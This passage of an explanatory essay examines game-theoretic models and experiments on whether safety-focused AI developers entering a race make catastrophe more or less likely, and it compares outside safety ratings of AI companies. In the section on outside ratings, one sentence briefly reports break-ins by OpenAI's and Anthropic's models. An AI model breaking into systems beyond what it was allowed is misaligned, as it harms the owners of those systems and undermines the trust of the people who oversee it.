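These figures apply to an incumbent that slows down, whereas a newcomer has no racing to give up. Gan does not calculate what happens when a careful laboratory joins two that are already racing, but his formulas give an answer if each laboratory brings a fixed hazard of its own. The two incumbents initially spend about 35% on capability, and the risk is about 56%. A newcomer that spends 0.06% barely changes either figure, and the risk becomes 57%. A newcomer that spends 5% or 10% has a real chance of winning,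 so each incumbent is less likely to win, has less to lose, and spends more. If the newcomer spends 5%, the incumbents increase their spending to 44% and the risk rises to 65%. If it spends 10%, they increase their spending to 46% and the risk rises to 68%.

On these assumptions, a careful newcomer never makes the race safer, though it does less harm than a newcomer that races at full speed, which would raise the risk to 75%. The result is this pessimistic partly because the newcomer contributes only its slower pace. It shares no safety research, and its systems are no safer than an incumbent's would be at the same pace.

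### A commitment that makes rivals slow down

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about the effects of one firm's caution. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), if a firm can convincingly commit to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In the paper's abstract, the researchers claim only that commitment devices can improve welfare "in some environments".

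Gan's model holds safety spending fixed, so a laboratory that slows down simply serves more customers. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, the laboratory can put the resources it frees into safety, so both the slower pace and the extra spending can make it safer. The same is true of a rival that follows it.

A hypothetical race shows how a commitment can be worthwhile. Two firms compete for a prize of 100, and each divides its budget between speed and safety. A firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending on speed. Its chance of causing a disaster equals the fraction of its own budget that it spends on speed, and a disaster caused by either firm destroys the prize. Without a commitment, each firm spends a third of its budget on speed. The risk of disaster is then 56%, and each firm's expected winnings are 22.2.

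Suppose firm A binds itself to spending only a quarter of its budget on speed. Firm B's best response is to cut its spending on speed to 31%. The risk falls to 48%, and the expected payoffs rise to 23.2 for A and 28.6 for B. Both gain, but B gains far more, so each would prefer the other to make the commitment.

The shared budget alone does not produce this result. In the example, the firms have nothing except the prize. If there were four firms, and each also had a business worth 100 that it would keep unless there was a disaster, each would spend 13.0% of its budget on speed. If one firm halved that share, the other three would raise theirs to 13.7%. The threshold is N(N − 2), as in Gan's model.

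The optimistic result therefore probably differs from Gan's more because of the size of the prize than because of the budget. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that firms see enormous value in reaching AGI first. If that value is far greater than that of everything else a firm owns, rivals will want to slow down under Gan's condition too.

Both results assume that the careful developer keeps its word. In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge by all the laboratories to move at the pace a common rule would set would collapse, because each laboratory would gain by speeding up again.

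### When the leader can wait for its rival

In Gan's model and in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues', firms choose their speed only once, but real developers watch one another and can adjust. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can each speed up, slow down or pause at any time. They ask when firms interested only in profit would hold back without a government forcing them to.

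Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, which represents what safety research and institutions can currently handle, advances at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while the leading firm is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold, a disaster could happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. That risk can grow as the leading firm moves further ahead of the threshold, but the trailing firm doesn't add to it.

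A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

The firms might race, always going at full speed, or they might follow what Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. Under pacing, the follower races until it catches up. The leader goes as far above the threshold as it finds worthwhile, which may be no distance at all, then pauses until the threshold or its rival reaches it. Once the firms are level and on the threshold, both advance at speed g and there is no further risk.

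Whether the firms race or pace depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant level of danger that would harm a firm as much as the danger it actually faces in a race starting from the threshold.

| Effective hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff is the extra growth in profit both firms get by racing together instead of pacing together. If the hazard is below this cutoff, racing is worth more to them than safety, and either firm would abandon an arrangement to pace. The upper cutoff is the extra growth in profit a firm gets by speeding up while its rival does not. If the hazard is above this cutoff, a leader on the threshold would hold back for a while even against a rival that never slows down.

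When the effective hazard is between the cutoffs, whether a firm does better by racing or slowing down depends on what it expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. The leader is on the threshold, slightly ahead of the follower. If the leader races, its expected payoff is 0.345 for each unit of current profit. If it slows down and the follower keeps racing after catching up, the leader loses its lead in exchange for a short period of safety, and its payoff is 0.340. If the follower also slows down once the firms are level, the leader's payoff is 0.370 by Fudenberg and Koh's formulas.

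The leader gains much more from slowing down if the follower also slows down than it loses if the follower keeps racing. With these numbers, it should slow down if it thinks there is at least a 17% chance that the follower will do the same. But if it is sure that the follower will keep racing, it will race too, and both firms will be worse off than if they had both slowed down.

### Caution from in front and from behind

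In this model, only the leader's capability creates danger, so a leader that pauses makes the world safer at once. A follower that slows down removes no danger, and it makes the leader less willing to wait, because the leader would have to pause for longer before the two could advance together. A careful follower therefore helps most by catching up as fast as possible and then slowing down.

This result supports Anthropic's argument that a safety-focused developer needs to be at the frontier. But a reckless developer would behave the same way until it caught up, so the leader has to guess which kind of follower it faces. The result also assumes that systems just behind the frontier are harmless. If they are not, rushing to catch up is itself dangerous.

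Pausing is also less attractive when the leader is already far above the safety threshold, because the wait is long and existing systems remain dangerous throughout it. Beyond a certain distance above the threshold, even two evenly matched firms would do better to keep racing. A developer that plans to slow down once the danger is obvious may therefore find that neither it nor its rival still wants to.

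### Faster safety research and hidden progress

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because firms can advance more quickly without risk and so have less to gain by racing. Suppose the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.3, with α = 2 and β = 1 as before.

| Speed of safety progress, g | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Equilibrium at a hazard of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing only |
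| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Pacing only |

Faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, which encourages it, but Fudenberg and Koh show that this effect never outweighs the opposing one in their model. Still, if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with the distance above the threshold, mutual racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the maximum rate of capability progress.

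The model treats safety progress, g, as fixed and doesn't specify where it comes from, so neither firm can change it. A developer that raised g for everyone, as LawZero hopes to, could move both firms from racing to pacing without being near the frontier itself.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder. Developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, and Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag between building a capability and revealing it. In this version, a capability also earns profits and creates danger only once the firm deploys it. During the lag, a firm can race while its rival sees nothing unusual and continues to pace, and by the time the rival notices, it is too late to retake the lead.

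The firms can tolerate a longer lag when the danger is greater. With the same α, β and g of 0.5, and future profits discounted as in the earlier example, the formulas give a maximum lag of 0.09 units of time if the hazard is a constant 0.6, and 0.61 if it is 0.9. If the hazard is 1 or higher, the firms can keep pacing however long the lag, because neither would want to race even in secret. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when the danger is real but moderate.

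Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a firm could benefit from committing to reveal its internal progress, for example by giving an outside evaluator such as METR a permanent place inside the company. When firms can respond to what they see, openness allows each to slow down without fear of being surprised by a rival. Openness could increase the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams choose once and cannot respond.

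### Why unconditional caution can fail

Between the two cutoffs, firms can sustain pacing because each expects the other to resume racing if it doesn't slow down. A developer so committed to safety that it would never race doesn't give its rival this reason to slow down.

Suppose again that the hazard is 0.9 and both firms are level and on the threshold. If both pace, a firm can expect 0.400 for each unit of current profit. If it races, it can expect 0.417 if its rival keeps pacing regardless, but only 0.345 if the rival immediately races too. A firm that cares only about profit would therefore race against an unconditionally careful rival and pace alongside one that would race in response.

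A careful developer that wants its rivals to slow down may do better to promise caution only for as long as they are cautious too. This implies a threat to drop its caution if they do not, which is uncomfortable for an organisation whose purpose is to avoid disaster, because carrying out the threat would increase the danger. If rivals suspect that it would never do so, they have less reason to slow down.

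*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, also considers firms that each fear the other might be the type that never stops. Stopping is final in their model. When trust is low, both firms race until disaster. When it is moderate, they may stop immediately or race to disaster. When it is high, two sensible firms very rarely race forever.

A developer with a reputation for caution could make its rival more willing to stop by giving it reason to believe that it won't be stopping alone. But learning of a rival's decision sooner does not always help, because a firm that will soon know whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for the rival to go first. At moderate levels of trust, slightly better monitoring can make an early stop impossible to sustain, although much better monitoring makes it sustainable again.

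*Racing to Ruin* also finds a limit to what a careful firm can achieve by stopping alone. It assumes that a rival's progress never reduces a firm's benefit from advancing further. Stopping early can therefore weaken the other firm's incentive to continue, but that incentive will still be at least as strong as it would be with no competitor. If a firm with no competitor would stop only after reaching a dangerous point, one firm's restraint cannot prevent the danger.

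### What a safety-focused firm would change

Neither firm in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* has a safety mission, and each cares about a disaster only because it would end its own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about some of the harm to society. They do not work out what happens when only one firm does, but their results suggest an answer.

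If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, a safety-focused leader can pause, but this delays progress only until its profit-seeking rival catches up and passes it. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, even profit-seeking firms have reason to hold back, so a safety mission makes less difference.

A safety-focused leader can make the most difference in races that fall between the cutoffs. There, two profit-seeking firms may be stuck in a race that both would like to leave, because neither expects the other to slow down. In the earlier example, the leader lost only about 1.5% of its expected payoff by slowing down while its rival kept racing. A developer that cares about more than profit could accept that loss to find out whether its rival would slow down too. This would work only if the developer were already in the lead and its rival could see that it had slowed down.

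The model also assumes that the same two firms compete throughout. It would fit fairly well if a safety-focused developer took over one of them. If the developer joined as a third firm, the leader would have another competitor to wait for, and pacing would depend on all three slowing down when they drew level.

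## How much safer, and how capable, must the entrant be?

A safety-focused entrant usually starts out weaker than the developers it joins. In a hypothetical race where only the winner can cause a disaster, two incumbents each have a performance of 1 and a 20% risk of causing one if they win. The entrant has a performance of 0.25 and a risk of 10%. If each developer's chance of winning is proportional to its performance, the entrant wins one time in nine. Its entry lowers the overall risk from 20% to 18.9%, but the gain disappears if the incumbents respond to the added competition by letting their own risk rise to 21.25%.

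A stronger or safer entrant leaves more room for such a reaction.

| Entrant's performance | Entrant's risk | Entrant's chance of winning | Overall risk if incumbents don't react | Incumbents' risk at which the gain vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10% | 11% | 18.9% | 21.25% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 11% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 20% | 18.0% | 22.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 33% | 16.7% | 25% |
| 4 | 10% | 67% | 13.3% | 40% |

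The last column shows how far the incumbents' risk can rise before the entrant does harm. This limit is the entrant's performance multiplied by its safety advantage in percentage points, divided by the number of incumbents. For the weak entrant, it is 0.25 × 10 / 2, or 1.25 points. Doubling that entrant's performance would raise the limit as much as removing its remaining risk.

Under every-developer risk, the total still rises to 42.4% when the entrant is weak, the same as when it is as strong as the incumbents. A weak system is probably less able to cause a disaster in practice, but an entrant that hopes to influence the race cannot stay weak.

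An entrant would also find it hard to be half as risky as the incumbents. In Gan's model, if laboratories keep racing, raising the share of computing power each devotes to safety from 5% to 25% lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%.

### What speed and safety cost

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines which developer a government or cloud company should help if it wants a safer race. In the paper's model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. The government or cloud company helps a developer by lowering the price of that computing power, much as cloud companies already offer favoured partners special terms.

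A developer's performance, p, depends on x, the computing power it spends on performance:

p = B·x^β

B measures how productive the developer is, and β measures how quickly performance grows with computing power. If β is 0.5, a developer needs sixteen times the computing power to quadruple its performance. Experiments on neural networks support this general form.

Safety, s, depends on y, the computing power the developer spends on safety, and on how powerful its system is:

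s = A·y^α / p^θ

The parameter A measures how productive safety work is, and α measures how quickly safety grows with computing power. The evidence that safety grows this way comes from only a few benchmarks. The exponent θ measures the strength of the tradeoff between safety and performance. If θ is positive, more powerful systems are harder to make safe. If it is zero, performance has no effect on safety, and if it is negative, better performance makes a system safer. Jensen and colleagues think θ could be low or negative in a market like the one for self-driving cars, where customers want both safety and performance.

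The number s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so the chance of avoiding one is s/(1 + s). Odds of 4 mean a risk of 20%, and odds of 9 a risk of 10%. As in the examples above, developer i wins the contest with probability

q_i = p_i / (p_1 + … + p_n)

where n is the number of developers. Under every-developer risk, the chance that there is no disaster is the product of all the developers' chances of avoiding one:

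σ = s_1/(1 + s_1) × … × s_n/(1 + s_n)

Under winner-only risk, it is their average, weighted by how likely each is to win:

σ = q_1·s_1/(1 + s_1) + … + q_n·s_n/(1 + s_n)

The winner receives 1 if there is no disaster, and the losers receive nothing. If there is a disaster, each developer loses d. All of them pay for their computing power whatever happens.

These formulas show why an entrant may struggle to stay safe as it grows. If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1, the weak entrant must use sixteen times as much computing power for performance as it does now to match the incumbents. If it uses no more for safety, its odds of avoiding a disaster fall from 9 to 2.25, and its risk rises from 10% to 31%, well above the incumbents' 20%. To keep its risk at 10%, it must also use sixteen times as much for safety.

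Extra resources therefore don't necessarily make a developer safer. Jensen and colleagues find that when all developers are alike, cheaper computing power makes the race more dangerous if θ is greater than α/β. In the example, if θ is 2, a developer that quadruples its spending on both performance and safety doubles its performance but halves its odds of avoiding a disaster.

Jensen and colleagues could not solve the model with algebra, so they computed its Nash equilibria numerically. Their program adjusts each developer's spending in response to the others' until none wants to change its own. They checked their claims under many combinations of assumptions, mostly with two developers, and describe them as robust observations rather than strict mathematical results.

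Developers also cannot enter or leave the race in the model, so a subsidy to an existing developer has to stand in for entry. Funding a weak developer until it can compete is similar to founding a new one, but it is less dangerous under every-developer risk because it adds no new source of risk.

### When help for a careful developer backfires

A large enough subsidy for computing power makes the race safe, whichever developer receives it. The developer's rivals can no longer compete, so it has little reason to hurry and can spend heavily on safety. The chance of disaster then falls towards zero. A smaller subsidy can increase the risk, because the developer spends part of it on performance while its rivals are still competing.

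This result assumes that developers value performance only because it helps them win. A developer that wants powerful AI sooner for its own sake might keep hurrying even after its rivals give up. The subsidy must also be far larger than anything a safety-focused developer has received. Even Anthropic, with its higher revenue, has not forced OpenAI out of the race.

With a smaller subsidy, the result depends on how much the developers differ. Jensen and colleagues call a developer safety-conscious if it believes that safety is expensive, meaning that A is low. In their main example, A is 10 for both developers. One knows this, but the other thinks A is higher and so spends too little on safety.

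Under winner-only risk, subsidising the realistic developer is better if its overconfident rival thinks safety is almost free. If their beliefs are closer, subsidising the overconfident one can be better. Jensen and colleagues warn that subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often makes the race more dangerous.

A hypothetical example shows why a small difference in safety may not be enough. Two developers each have a 50% chance of winning, and the less careful one has a risk of 20%. Help for the more careful developer raises its chance of winning to 60%. The less careful developer, now behind, cuts corners, and its risk rises to 22%.

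| Careful developer's risk | Overall risk without help | Overall risk with help |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 19.0% | 19.6% |
| 12% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| 5% | 12.5% | 11.8% |

The less careful developer reacts the same way in every row, but the benefit of having the careful one win more often varies. That benefit makes up for the reaction only if the careful developer's risk is below 12%.

Under every-developer risk, who wins doesn't affect safety, so this benefit disappears. Helping the careful developer then reduces risk only if it makes that developer safer by enough to offset its rival's reaction. Jensen and colleagues find that even a very large difference in beliefs no longer guarantees that the realistic developer is the better one to subsidise.

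They also compare developers that differ in how productive they are. If the safety-performance tradeoff is strong, subsidising the more productive developer is safer than subsidising the less productive one. A bigger lead reduces the competitive pressure on the likely winner, while helping the other developer catch up makes both cut corners on safety. If the tradeoff is very strong, the safest choice is to subsidise neither.

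When the tradeoff between safety and performance is weak and every developer can cause a disaster, it is safer to subsidise the weaker developer. Under these conditions, both developers are willing to invest in safety even in a close race, and the main danger is that the weaker one falls behind and neglects safety to keep up. A careful entrant that almost catches the leader is therefore much less worrying when the tradeoff is weak. When it is strong, the result resembles Armstrong and colleagues' finding that a narrow lead is dangerous.

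### Why is the rival careless?

In an appendix, Jensen and colleagues instead define the safety-conscious developer as the one that would lose more in a disaster, twice as much as its rival in several of their examples. Both developers here agree on how hard safety is to achieve. Under many assumptions, subsidising the rival is safer than subsidising the safety-conscious developer.

The careless developer is more sensitive to competition. If it falls behind, it reduces its safety efforts to catch up, and the careful developer may not be able to compensate by spending more on safety. If the careless developer gets the subsidy, it moves ahead and can take more care, while the careful developer falls behind but still gives up little safety.

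In another invented example, the careful developer always has a risk of 5%. The careless one has a risk of 10% when it is ahead, 20% when the two are level and 30% when it is behind. Helping either developer gives that developer a 60% chance of winning.

| Who receives help | Winner-only risk | Every-developer risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 12.5% | 24% |
| The careful developer | 15% | 33.5% |
| The careless developer | 8% | 14.5% |

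The result depends on how strongly the careless developer reacts. If its risk stayed at 20% whether it was ahead or behind, helping the careful developer would lower the winner-only risk to 11%. Jensen and colleagues also found cases where the subsidy should go to the developer that fears a disaster more. In one case, safety work is ten times as productive as in their basic example, performance work is half as productive, and the tradeoff between safety and performance is strong.

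It therefore matters why an incumbent is careless. If it understands the danger and cuts corners only to keep up, a careful entrant may push it to cut more, and a comfortable lead would do more than competition to make it safe. An incumbent that sees hardly any danger would probably stay careless even with a lead, so there is more to gain from beating it.

Both kinds of developer probably exist. Demis Hassabis has said he would be willing to slow down if everyone else did, which suggests that competition is part of the problem at Google DeepMind. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, criticises the leaders of the French developer Mistral for playing down the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismissing them.

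Jensen and colleagues assume in their model that every developer wants to win. They note that their reasoning about whom to subsidise does not apply to a developer that cares only about safety. Of the entrants, LawZero comes closest to being such a developer.

### Founders as judges of their own safety

A developer with a safety mission can still be overconfident. Founders who sincerely but wrongly believe they have found a cheap way to make AI safe would correspond to the careless developers in Jensen and colleagues' main example. For example, if Safe Superintelligence is wrong to think it can put safety first without losing speed, it may unknowingly spend too little on safety.

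The people who start safety-focused laboratories may be those who most overrate their own safety. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a general form of this problem, in which several altruistic people can each take an action that affects everyone. Each estimates the action's value, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful, one person who mistakenly estimates its value as positive is enough to cause the harm.

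Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and the harm is as large as a typical error (one standard deviation). One person deciding alone will wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%, even if none of them is selfish or biased. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

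Founding a laboratory involves the same kind of selection. Suppose that 50 groups are considering starting one, and that all of them would be as risky as the incumbents, at 20%. Each group estimates its own risk with a typical error of 5 percentage points, and enters only if its estimate is 10% or lower. Each group has only a 2.3% chance of entering, but there is a 68% chance that at least one will. Every laboratory founded this way would sincerely but wrongly believe that it was at least twice as safe as its rivals.

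Founders can make the same mistake about their rivals. Bostrom and colleagues describe how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could set off an enormous explosion. At first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues and started Britain's own project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project. His reasoning was close to that of founders who enter because they expect someone worse to get there first, though Bostrom and colleagues do not claim that his decision made the world worse.

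Their model does not fit entry perfectly. It assumes that an action's value doesn't depend on who takes it, whereas safety-focused founders think it matters a great deal who builds powerful AI. It also fits best when one person's action determines the outcome. That may be true of the first laboratory to start a race, but each later entrant has an effect of its own.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should be more cautious and, before acting, ask what they would think if everyone else who could act had decided against it. In one version of the model, an action is as likely to be good as bad, and its true value varies as much as the errors in people's estimates. A person deciding alone should then act on any positive estimate. With two people, each should act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54 times the typical error, and with four, only if it exceeds the typical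 error.

They could also share their evidence or hold a majority vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if only those able to act can vote, people who think the action is a bad idea may have no vote because they never developed the ability to take it. A vote among frontier AI developers would likewise leave out researchers who chose not to build such systems because they thought it too dangerous.

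An online reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, draws on Bostrom and colleagues' admission in the original paper that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have stopped them. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, might have stayed silent if he had deferred to the colleagues who also had access to them.

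Bostrom and colleagues answer that acting alone may have been useful in the past because other pressures made people too deferential. Founders of AI laboratories face little such pressure today, since investors have put billions of dollars into new laboratories. This defence of acting alone is therefore weaker for founders than for whistleblowers.

### What outside ratings can check

Supporters of safety-focused entry can reply that outsiders can compare developers' safety, so nobody has to take founders at their word. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, publishes one of the best-known comparisons. For its July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using a scale from 0 to 4.3. Robert Trager, who helped develop the subsidy model, was on the panel.

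The 2025 scores below come from the July and December editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*.

| Developer | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |

Anthropic came first each time, which is some evidence that its safety mission affects how it works. In July 2026 it was about 2 points ahead of xAI but only 0.38 ahead of OpenAI. In Jensen and colleagues' terms, it might be much more careful than one rival and only somewhat more careful than another. OpenAI scored only 0.27 points higher than Google DeepMind, the rival its founders feared, and both got a C overall.

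The leaders are even closer on existential safety, the category that covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI both received a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. Nobody knows how to convert these grades into a chance of disaster, so a developer with a C+ could be half as risky as one with a C, or just as risky.

The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and cannot verify what companies claim. A company that discloses little may get a low grade even if its private safety work is good. The institute stopped collecting evidence for the 2026 edition on 3 June, before that summer's disclosures about break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

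Some of the indicators also reflect the institute's own views. One records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, which came last, objected that the method did not suit its approach to developing AI. Mistral was also one of four companies that did not answer the institute's survey.

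SaferAI, a French nonprofit, focuses on frontier safety frameworks, the policies developers publish on what safeguards they will require as their systems become more dangerous. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. An entrant could therefore have a far better framework than most of its rivals just by copying what others already do, although a better framework would not necessarily make its systems safer.

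Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that an earlier SaferAI review found that no company had strong risk management, not even Anthropic, which is among the developers best known for safety.

Outside ratings also come too late to help founders decide whether to start a laboratory, because there is nothing yet to rate. The Future of Life Institute chooses companies to rate mainly because they have released some of the most capable models, so the 2026 edition of its ratings covers neither Safe Superintelligence nor LawZero. Ratings can still help customers, investors and governments decide which existing developer to support.

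## What happens to careful developers in simulated and experimental races?

In the models so far, developers work out their best response to one another. Real managers often just copy whatever seems to be working for a competitor. Evolutionary game theory studies populations that behave this way, and Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) used it in *To regulate or not* to model an AI race as a game. Researchers have since run that game on simulated networks, with people and with language models. All four studies have The Anh Han as an author, so they share many assumptions as well as the game.

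### A race in which developers copy success

Two developers race over many rounds, and in each round they work either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs 1 per round, while unsafe work costs nothing and, in the main example, is 1.5 times as fast. Each round the two share a market worth 4 in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish also wins a prize of 10,000, which they split if they tie. A developer that works unsafely may be found out in any round, and then earns nothing from the market that round. It also risks a disaster that wipes out all its earnings but does no harm to its rival or the public.

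The simulated population has 100 developers. Each developer compares its earnings with another's and is more likely to copy the other's strategy the more the other earns. Some developers are always safe and some are always unsafe. Conditional developers start safe and then do whatever their opponent did in the previous round.

The outcome depends mainly on how long the race lasts. If the race takes 100 rounds of safe work, the prize is worth far more than the market. With a 60% risk of disaster and a 50% chance of being found out each round, the payoff formulas give these average earnings per round.

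| | Safe rival | Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe developer** | 51 | 1.8 |
| **Unsafe developer** | 60.5 | 30.6 |

A developer earns more by working unsafely, whatever its rival does, so unsafe work spreads, even though everyone would earn more if all worked safely. Conditional developers, which work safely only if their rival does, do no better, because against an unsafe rival they fall half a step behind in the first round and never catch up.

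Han and colleagues reduce the short race to two thresholds for the case where only the prize matters. Let s be the speed of unsafe work relative to safe work, and p the risk of disaster. Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast as two safe ones but keep the prize with probability 1 − p, so developers do better if they are all safe when p is above 1 − 1/s. Safety is more likely to displace unsafe work than the reverse only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between the two thresholds, developers that copy success end up working unsafely, although they would all do better if they all worked safely.

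Even when the disaster risk is above 78%, a lone careful developer can still earn less than its unsafe rivals. With the same payoffs, safe developers earn more than unsafe ones at a 90% risk only once they make up about 14% of the field. At 80% they need about 39%, and below about 66% they don't earn more at any share. When more than two teams compete at once, unsafe work wins against everyone's interest over a wider range of risks, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, and that team finishes first.

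If the race takes a million rounds, the prize hardly matters compared with what developers earn in each round. Safe strategies can now compete with unsafe ones. The next table gives the disaster risk above which each safe strategy is more likely to replace unsafe work than to be replaced by it, again calculated from the payoff formulas.

| Chance of being found out each round | Always safe | Conditional |
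|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56% | 25% |
| 30% | 34% | 23% |
| 50% | Any risk | 17% |

When unsafe developers are rarely caught, conditional safety does much better than unconditional safety, because an unsafe rival can exploit it for at most one round. This resembles Fudenberg and Koh's result that a developer sustains restraint better if it would respond to a rival's racing by racing too. When unsafe developers are often caught, unconditional safety does better, because a safe developer gets the whole market in any round when its rival is caught.

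The conditional strategy succeeds partly because of a questionable feature of the payoffs. It cuts corners in almost every round against an unsafe rival, yet the formula assigns it no risk of disaster. If it had the same risk as the rival it copies, the 25% in the table would become about 50%.

Han and colleagues also measure welfare by what the developers themselves earn, and conclude that governments should sometimes encourage risk-taking in a long race, where too much safety holds back useful products. A founder who worries about harm to everyone else would not accept that measure, because it leaves that harm out. In one variant, the developers share the cost of a disaster. This doesn't change the short-race results, but it makes unsafe work more attractive in the long race because the developer that causes the damage pays for only part of it.

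### Developers that never abandon safety

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) contains the simulation that most closely models a committed safety-focused entrant. The simulation places always-safe and always-unsafe developers on a network, where linked developers compete and can copy each other. The main networks have 1,000 developers with four links each on average, but a few hubs have many more.

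Uneven networks of this kind reduce unsafe work in short races across most combinations of speed and disaster risk. A regular grid, in which every developer has the same number of links, makes almost no difference. Hubs matter because a developer's success is measured by its total earnings from all its races. Hubs have many links, so they tend to earn more in total, and other developers copy them. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's earnings by its number of links, most of the improvement disappears.

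They then make some developers permanently safe, starting with the best connected. In a short race with a 50% risk of disaster, unsafe work falls sharply as these hubs become safe, falls more slowly as moderately connected developers follow, and then levels off. The effect is stronger in networks where a developer's rivals also tend to compete with each other. At a disaster risk of 10%, where all developers earn more by being unsafe, the rest of the population changes much more gradually.

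In the long race, one committed developer among 1,000, placed at the largest hub, is usually enough to make the whole population safe. But unsafe developers in these runs have a 60% chance of being found out each round, and by the payoff formulas a safe developer then earns more than an unsafe one against either kind of rival. The committed developer is therefore spreading a practice that is already more profitable for each developer. Safety spreads even at a disaster risk of 10%, where the developers would together earn more by being unsafe.

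Developers committed to safety achieve very little without a special position. Cimpeanu and colleagues made 10% of developers permanently safe in a population where everyone competes with everyone, and the other 90% hardly changed. They suggest that the safe developers would have more influence if the others copied successful developers less strictly. Extra resources help only slightly. In one test, they gave a small number of well-connected safe developers a bonus equivalent to moving faster. In another, they gave them so many resources that any neighbour comparing itself with one would copy it. Neither change made the race safe.

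These results are more encouraging for someone who can persuade a leading developer to prioritize safety than for someone founding a new laboratory. In the growing networks that Cimpeanu and colleagues use, a newcomer arrives with only two links, and most hubs are among the oldest members. Frontier AI also looks more like the population without hubs, because a handful of companies all compete with and watch one another. A company such as Anthropic might be a hub among the many smaller firms that build AI products, so its example could spread further there than among its closest rivals.

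### People in the same race

In the simulations, developers copy more successful developers according to a fixed rule. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 completed the experiment. Participants played in pairs, each as a company, and could see each other's previous choices and progress.

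A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. If both players chose safe in a round, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

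Unsafe choices also raised a player's risk of losing everything they had earned in the race. The risk was the share of the player's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Only players who won or tied faced this risk.

Under these rules, a player who is always safe is easy to exploit. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90%. A player who is unsafe once and safe afterwards beats an always-safe opponent by half a step, with only a 10% risk of losing the winnings. That player can expect about 99 points and the opponent gets 8.6, whereas two always-safe players would get 59 each. Fernández Domingos and Han find that always being safe is never a Nash equilibrium once players can base their choices on what the other did.

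At the 90% level, the equilibrium strategy is to start safe and then copy the opponent. Against an unsafe opponent, a player using this strategy stays half a step behind, so it loses the prize but avoids the risk. This is odd for an AI race, because a developer that loses to a reckless rival might still suffer the disaster its rival causes.

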